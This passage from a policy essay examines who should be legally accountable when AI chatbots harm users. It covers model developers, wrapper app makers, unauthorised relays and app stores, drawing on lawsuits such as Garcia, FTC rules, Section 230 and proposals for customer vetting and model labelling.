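At that stage, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they support a plausible claim. The ruling therefore didn't establish that Google had supplied a component, that the component was defective or that it had contributed to Sewell's death. It also doesn't bind other courts. Conway also said she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that point.

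A trial or an appeal might have answered these questions. But FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle this and several other families' lawsuits (*AI Companion Laws 2026* (2026)), so there was no verdict on the component theory.

### Would the theory reach an ordinary API supplier?

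A family suing OpenAI over something Kumma told their child while running on GPT-4o would have an easier case than Garcia's in one respect. They wouldn't have to prove where the technology came from, because OpenAI's model generated the bear's answers.

The plaintiffs would still have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm. OpenAI's admission that safeguards can weaken in long conversations would help them. OpenAI could reply that GPT-4o was reasonably safe for adults and that FoloToy had put it in a teddy bear without an age setting or adequate filters.

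The second theory looks weaker against a company that only sells API access. Conway cited an earlier case in which a manufacturer designed seats with a carmaker, yet the court found that this was not substantial participation in building them into the car. A developer that gives every customer the same API and documentation is even less involved. But one whose engineers help a toymaker adjust its filters is closer to Google's alleged position, so the rule could discourage some developers from helping.

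The source of the defect also matters. Garcia's complaint focused on how human the characters seemed, and in a wrapper, much of that impression comes from the app maker's system prompt. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025), Conway reasoned that alleged defects in the app's design had made the harmful conversations possible. That reasoning would often support holding the app maker liable rather than its supplier.

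Lawsuits over ChatGPT, including one by Adam Raine's parents, don't settle how duties divide between a model's developer and an app's operator, because OpenAI both trained the model and ran the app. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California in 2024 let a job applicant argue that Workday was an agent of the employers that used its screening software, because they had allegedly handed it the task of rejecting applicants. That decision was preliminary and concerned discrimination law. It offers limited help to someone injured by a companion app, because the app's maker usually hasn't asked OpenAI to run the service on its behalf.

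### False claims and borrowed names

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against any company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. An app maker could face such action if it advertises GPT-5 but serves a cheaper model, or if it promises robust parental controls and doesn't provide them. The FTC need not prove intent to deceive, so an app maker could be responsible for a false claim that it believed because its relay had misled it.

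The FTC can stop a false claim more easily than it can get customers' money back. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, it has had fewer ways to obtain refunds for ordinary deception. It has stronger powers when a company breaks a specific FTC rule, such as the one covering impostors.

The impersonation rule, which took effect in April 2024, forbids posing as a business or misrepresenting a connection with one. It lets the FTC seek refunds and civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. An app that copies ChatGPT's name and icon to pass as OpenAI's product would be an obvious target. The rule doesn't cover a wrapper that truthfully names its model, or an app maker that uses its own name but lies about which model its app uses.

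When the FTC adopted its impersonation rule, it left out a proposed ban on knowingly supplying impostors with the tools they use, and proposed a new version for further comment. Such a ban could have applied to some suppliers behind an impostor app, but not to a model developer that didn't know what its customer was doing.

FTC cases about AI products have mostly concerned exaggerated claims about performance. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay never tested whether its "robot lawyer" worked as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC cited tests in which it was 53% accurate. The same law would apply to a false claim about which model an app uses, though neither company posed as ChatGPT or secretly substituted one model for another.

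The FTC also enforces the federal children's privacy law, which requires services aimed at children under 13 to get parental consent before collecting their personal information. In 2025 the government brought a case against Apitor, a maker of robot toys, because another company's software in its companion app had allegedly collected children's locations without consent. The toymaker was responsible for the software it had built into its product. A talking bear that sends recordings of children to outside companies raises the same issue.

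State attorneys general can sue under similar laws, without a special chatbot statute. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Kentucky's lawsuit over chatbot harms relies on data privacy and deceptive-practices laws.

### When an app store can be liable

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. In *Diep v. Apple*, a case much like those of the AI impostors, customers lost cryptocurrency after downloading a fake wallet app from the App Store. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred claims based on Apple's failure to keep the app out.

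The court found that Section 230 did not protect Apple's own statements about the store and its review process, because Apple had written them. The customers' claims over those statements still failed because they had not described the alleged deception in enough detail. Someone who installed a fake ChatGPT app after reading a specific and false assurance from Apple might have a stronger claim.

Courts have found other limits:

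- In 2022 a federal judge in California allowed claims that Apple, Google and Facebook had unlawfully processed payments for casino-style apps, because processing a payment is different from publishing an app.
- In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an appeals court in Philadelphia held that the platform's recommendations could be its own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. Other courts have taken a broader view of the protection.

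The TikTok reasoning might apply to the stores' own search suggestions for "nudify" apps. The payment ruling is less useful to someone who bought an overpriced ChatGPT lookalike, because charging too much for a working app is not illegal in itself. The customer would first have to show that the sale broke some other law.

Section 230 probably protects the company that runs a chatbot less than it protects an app store, because the store lists apps that others wrote, while the chatbot company produces the answers with its own system. Courts have not settled this question. In *Garcia*, the companies relied mainly on free speech and on the argument that Character.AI was not a product.

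### Age checks by the stores

Texas requires app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. A federal judge blocked the law before it could take effect in January 2026. An appeals court then paused that order, finding that Texas would probably win, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*.

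On 6 July, the Supreme Court declined to block Texas's app age verification law (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026). Texas could therefore enforce the law while the case continued (Cobler and Nguyen, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*, 2026), but the order did not decide whether it is constitutional. Utah and Louisiana passed similar laws in 2025.

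California chose a lighter system. Its Digital Age Assurance Act, which was due to take effect in January 2027 when it passed, requires a phone's operating system to collect the user's age during account setup. The app must then request a signal that gives one of four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Eichen and Leong explain that the law treats an app maker that receives this signal as knowing the user's age range, so the app maker can't claim ignorance under Adam's Law.

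A wrapper would then have a signal of the user's age without asking, but would still have to pass it on to the model.

The signal is also only as accurate as the age entered on the device, and it describes the account holder. If a parent set up a talking bear through their own phone, the signal would indicate an adult even if a four-year-old used the bear.

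## Where accountability should sit

European and American laws place most duties for a chatbot's safety on the app maker. That works for a company like FoloToy, which was identifiable, could repair its product and had a supplier that could cut it off. It works badly when the app maker is an anonymous impostor, or when a relay has changed what the model receives or returns.

| Case | Who could have foreseen the harm | Who could have prevented it most cheaply | Who acted | What prompted them |
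|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma (licensed wrapper) | FoloToy; OpenAI knew that safeguards could weaken in long chats | FoloToy, by testing long conversations | OpenAI suspended FoloToy, which changed its filters | PIRG's report |
| Chat & Ask AI leak (wrapper) | Codeway | Codeway, by correcting its database rules | Codeway | A warning from Harry |
| Fake Meta Ads Managers (impostors) | The operators; Apple, after Saleh's 2025 report | Apple, by checking who was advertising under Meta's name | Apple | Saleh's findings |
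| Disguised deepfake apps | The operators; Meta, which had banned their operator | The stores and Meta, by following the adverts | Google, then Apple | Unknown for Google; WIRED's questions for Apple |
| Talkie (run by a model developer) | MiniMax | MiniMax, with a stronger age check | Apple | Reporters' questions |
| Storm-2139 (resold stolen access) | The resellers | Microsoft and the customers whose keys leaked | Microsoft | Its own discovery |
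| Accounts used to copy Claude (relays) | The relays and their customers | Anthropic, by comparing accounts | Anthropic | Its own monitoring |
| Relays that swap models or rewrite commands | The relay operators | App makers, by buying official access | Nobody, as far as is publicly known | Not applicable |

The maker of a licensed wrapper can usually foresee harm and prevent it easily, and the model developer can put pressure on the maker through its account. An impostor app's operator intends the harm, so someone else has to stop it. On a phone, that is usually the app store, because the impersonated model developer may have no connection with the app. Unauthorised relays aren't listed in any store, and the model developer can ban a relay's accounts without learning whose requests passed through them, so the app maker that chose the relay is often the only company a user could name.

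Outsiders prompted most of these responses. OpenAI, for example, suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG's report. The clearest exceptions are the two cases in which resellers were taking a developer's own product, which Microsoft and Anthropic discovered themselves. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, since a developer that cuts off a bad toy on its own initiative has little reason to announce it. But the reseller cases show that developers can investigate their customers closely when they want to.

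### Five tests for placing a duty

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) bases its framework on transparency, incentives, efficacy and accountability. For chatbots, these principles lead to five practical tests: who knows the users, who controls the product, who can prevent harm cheaply, who profits, and who an injured person can find and get compensation from.

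Each party in the supply chain knows different things about the risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that the people using a system know most about how they will use it, but may not know about weaknesses that others found earlier in the chain. For example, FoloToy knew it was selling to families, while OpenAI knew about problems with long conversations. An app store doesn't see conversations, but it may know from the account that a child is downloading the app.

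The app maker has the most detailed control, because it manages the system prompt, memory, age check and stored chats. The developer controls how the model is trained and can end the app's access to the model. App stores can remove an app or refuse its adverts, but they can't adjust its behaviour, such as how much a companion flatters its users.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law, which puts liability on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. Who that is depends on the safeguard. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that limits on prohibited content are more reliable when built into the model than when every app maker has to build overlapping safeguards. If 1,000 app makers each spent $5,000 on such a filter, the total would be $5 million, while the model's developer might build it once for $500,000.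 App makers can check ages more cheaply, because the developer has no direct contact with users. An app store's cheapest safeguards are checks on the listing, such as comparing an app's icon with a famous one.

All three parties profit. The developer charges for each token, the app maker earns from subscriptions or toys, and the store takes commissions and sells adverts. Profit alone is a weak reason to hold a company liable, since an electricity company also profits from supplying a dangerous factory. Profit matters more when a company earns more by not checking for harm, as a store does when it sells adverts for "nudify" apps.

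The last test favours claims against large developers and the two main app stores, because they are easy to find and can pay. The same is true of some app makers, such as Mattel, but nobody could identify the maker of one plush toy.

### Who argues for what

OpenAI puts the main duty on the app maker and describes its own role as monitoring and enforcing its rules, as its spokesperson did after Kumma (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, 2025). The software industry group BSA argues more fully for this division in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*. It says developers can describe how they trained a model but generally don't know how other companies use it, while the company running the product can review its answers and receive complaints. BSA compares this to privacy law, which separates the company that decides how to use personal data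 from the one that processes it on that company's instructions.

The comparison helps developers less than it seems to. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, kept to a different view after a public consultation. Its *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* warns that companies using closed models may lack meaningful control over all the processing, because the developer's earlier decisions still shape it. It considers joint responsibility more likely where both parties still share aims or influence. The developers' ignorance is also partly a choice, since four of the five that PIRG tested didn't ask what their new customer was making.

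Children's advocates want developers to do more. Rachel Franz of Fairplay told NBC News that AI companies must scrutinize their customers more closely to keep their models out of children's products altogether. That would have stopped Kumma if it worked, but it would also stop a careful toymaker. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that it is difficult to blame the developer of a general-purpose model because its work is much further from the eventual harm than the work behind a single-purpose system. But the paper also finds a problem with treating the model as a mere component, because the legal doctrine on components assumes that they stay distinct from the finished product.

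Nadeze Connelly is asking a California court to hold Google responsible, along with Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, the maker of the companion app PolyBuzz (Barmann, 2026, *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured*). She alleges that YouTube showed her nine-year-old daughter an advert for the app although the girl's account belonged to a child under 13. The girl then allegedly downloaded it from Google's app store, Google Play, which labelled it 17+, and a character in the app described having sex with her. Neither company had commented by 4 December, and no court has tested the allegations.

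If the suit's allegations are true, Google knew the child's age and the app's rating, which were enough to act on without access to the conversation. The app maker would also be accountable, because the girl reportedly told the chatbot early on that she was under 13. PolyBuzz has a mode that blocks such conversations and that users can't turn off once it is on, so another question is why that mode wasn't on for her.

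Others would divide responsibility according to control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI product as a stack of layers and assigns each failure to whoever controls that layer. On this view, an app maker isn't responsible for layers it can't control, even if it is named as the product's owner. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) adds that a developer should bear less responsibility when someone downstream has removed its guardrails. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) asks Congress to give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to minors, with published safety evaluations. A member of the California State Senate (2026) took a similar approach when he sent OpenAI and Mattel a joint letter about their plans for children's products.

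Dividing accountability according to what each company controls fits the cases best. The developer answers for trained refusals, for warning customers about known weaknesses and for knowing what its customers sell. The app maker answers for the prompt, the age check, stored conversations and its choice of supplier. The store answers for the seller's identity, the listing, and its own adverts and recommendations. But each company could blame the next, leaving a family to work out which one failed before it can sue. The EU reduces that problem by making each company at fault liable for the full damage, which leaves the companies, who hold the logs, to argue over how to divide the liability.

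Shavell's analysis is also a reason not to exempt any party from liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that when several parties can each reduce a harm, one that faces no liability will tend to do too little to prevent it. OpenAI's duty to train a model well doesn't make FoloToy's testing unnecessary, or vice versa.

### Would developers have to watch everyone's traffic?

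A developer held responsible for its customers' apps has a reason to read what passes through them, including a hospital's records or a law firm's drafts. This is the most serious objection to developer responsibility. Some of that monitoring already exists. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that all four API vendors it examined offer some form of customer identification and request tracing. Google's Vertex AI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 90 days in its standard tier, three times as long as OpenAI's default. In August 2026, Anthropic was requiring business customers to accept 30 days' data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

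OpenAI is testing a less intrusive method, called Private Safety Processing, for customers whose data it has promised not to keep. Its older safety systems check each of these customers' exchanges separately and can miss misuse that appears only across several. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, the new system looks for patterns across related exchanges without letting staff see them. The content stays on the customer's own servers, or with OpenAI under encryption keys that the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal. In August, only early customers had access to the system. It is unclear whether a signal designed for serious misuse would detect a product such as a teddy bear that talks about sex.

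But a developer can learn a lot without reading conversations, as PIRG did by buying the bear. Privacy is therefore a poor argument against requiring developers to know their customers, though it is a good one against making them liable for every conversation they fail to inspect.

The objection about market power is harder to answer. A $2 million vetting department would cost 0.02% of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $20 million. Strict vetting would also give a few companies power over which apps exist, including apps that compete with their own. And it could push app makers towards open models that they run themselves, so the model's developer would have no account to suspend.

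Lawmakers could limit the duty to products for minors and a few other sensitive uses, and scale it to the developer's size. They could also require a developer to give reasons and hear an appeal before closing an account, except in an emergency, because an abrupt closure can hurt the children it is meant to protect. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* describes how parents had to tell their children that Moxie, an $800 robot companion, would stop talking because its maker was going out of business.

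### When the app maker is missing or broke

Holding app makers responsible requires a company that can be sued and can pay, and the worst offenders often hide or have no money. Even well-known companies can fail. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. It owed more than $50 million, and the sale was to start from a $20 million bid by Disney, as Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports. Character.AI had trained its own models, so it was not a simple wrapper, but a wrapper with fewer assets could fail in the same way. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the technology will probably remain in use under licence.

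The possibility of insolvency also weakens a company's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose an app maker has €100,000 in assets, and its chatbot has a one-in-ten chance of causing €1 million of harm. The expected harm is €100,000, so a safeguard that removes the risk is worth up to that much. But the company can lose only the €100,000 it owns, so its own expected loss is €10,000. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on the safeguard.

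Compulsory insurance would help with companies that are easy to find but too poor to pay damages, because insurers would charge more for a companion app with no age check. It would also make it harder for small firms to enter the market. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests pooled compensation, modelled on the American fund for vaccine injuries. About three-fifths of that fund's awards come from settlements, which don't establish whether a vaccine caused the injury. A fund for AI harms could likewise pay victims who can't prove which company's layer failed. If every company contributed the same amount, though, careful app makers would subsidise careless ones. The paper treats such funds as an addition to ordinary liability.

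App makers that victims can find, such as FoloToy and Codeway, should still be held accountable, but a second party should also be named in advance. The right one depends on how people reach the model. For a licensed wrapper, it is the model's developer, which accepted the app maker as a paying customer. For an impostor in an app store, it is the store, because the developer may have had no dealings with the app. When an app runs on an unauthorised relay, the app maker should answer for the relay's changes as well as its own, since it could have bought official access, or closed its app where it couldn't buy access. For an anonymous impostor that people download from the open web, there is no good second party, except perhaps whoever sold it advertising.

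### Checks on who is buying the model

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that developers vet customers, as banks do, before giving them access to capabilities with dangerous uses. Customers would prove their identity, and higher-risk ones would face closer checks. Children's products could justify similar vetting for a different reason.

A full review would burden a two-person tutoring start-up, so a developer could ask every customer whether their product is for minors and fully review only those who say yes. Because customers can lie, the developer could then check the other customers' answers against their system prompts and public product pages. The question would also have to reach customers who sign up as individuals instead of organisations. NBC News found that Anthropic's extra rules on products for minors never appeared to those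 customers. A determined fraudster would still get through with a bought identity, so vetting will do more to stop careless toymakers than to stop resellers.

A developer could instead turn protections for minors on by default in its API and let an app maker turn them off by declaring that its users are adults. OpenAI currently offers app makers optional teen-safety policies. Under a default, FoloToy would have had to declare that its teddy bear was for adults to turn the protections off, which would be hard to justify later. The default would also disrupt some legitimate services for adults. For example, a sexual health clinic's chatbot might stop answering questions until someone changed the setting.

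The default would also be only as good as the protections it applies. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that in October 2026, Common Sense Media rated OpenAI's own ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", partly because it didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Rules written for a 15-year-old would still be wrong for a four-year-old.

### Identifiers for individual users

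OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that app makers attach a user-specific code to each request, but doesn't require it. OpenAI can then block one person instead of the whole app, as its *Safety checks* explains, or hold back a reply while it runs further checks. Relays can pass these codes on to model providers, as Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

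The privacy objection is that a permanent code lets the developer connect everything a person types in an app. OpenAI suggests making the code by hashing a username or email address, which means scrambling it with a formula that is hard to reverse. But anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them with the same formula and look for a match. A random code that only the app maker can connect to an account would be safer. The app maker could also replace it every few months, though this would mean losing track of slower abuse.

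An age range would be more useful than an identity for protecting children. An app maker could pass on the age range from California's new phone signal without any code.

### Telling people what they are using

Cross, of PIRG, told Landymore that the public has an interest in finding out which models are behind the products people talk to. A label naming the model would help researchers most, since they could connect a bad answer to that model. Parents might wrongly assume that a toy labelled "GPT" has ChatGPT's parental controls. A better label would also include a notice that the model's developer doesn't run the product and the date the app maker last changed the model.

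An app's label can name the wrong model, even when the app maker believes it. PIRG found toys that misspelled the names of OpenAI's products. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by testing which obscure facts they reliably recall. It found that 7 of 28 resold endpoints didn't match the advertised model, and most of the mismatches involved expensive Claude models.

A public register could catch some false labels. Each developer would list the apps it had authorised to advertise its name, so anyone could have checked FoloToy's claim to offer GPT-5.1. App makers might object that a register would reveal their suppliers to rivals. Listing only children's products and products that already advertise the model would meet that objection for most companies. Customers might still mistake an entry for a safety certificate, although the register could confirm only that a company has an account with the developer,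 not that its toy is safe.

App stores could also ask for proof of permission before they list an app under a well-known name or icon. Apple already requires developers to have permission to use another developer's brand in this way, so it would only need to start checking. This would stop the cruder ChatGPT lookalikes with little effort. It would also delay honest developers whose names resemble a famous one, and a large company might refuse permission to a competitor. The check should therefore not apply to truthful descriptions of the underlying model, but it should cover adverts bought to appear in searches for a brand's name.

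Signed responses would give app makers better evidence than a label. The tested system covers only tool calls, but a model developer could also sign the model's name and the full text of its answer. Users would gain less, because many apps filter or shorten an answer before displaying it, which would invalidate the signature, and few users would know how to check one. The signature would mainly settle disputes between companies. An app maker that could have checked it and didn't would find it much harder to blame the relay.
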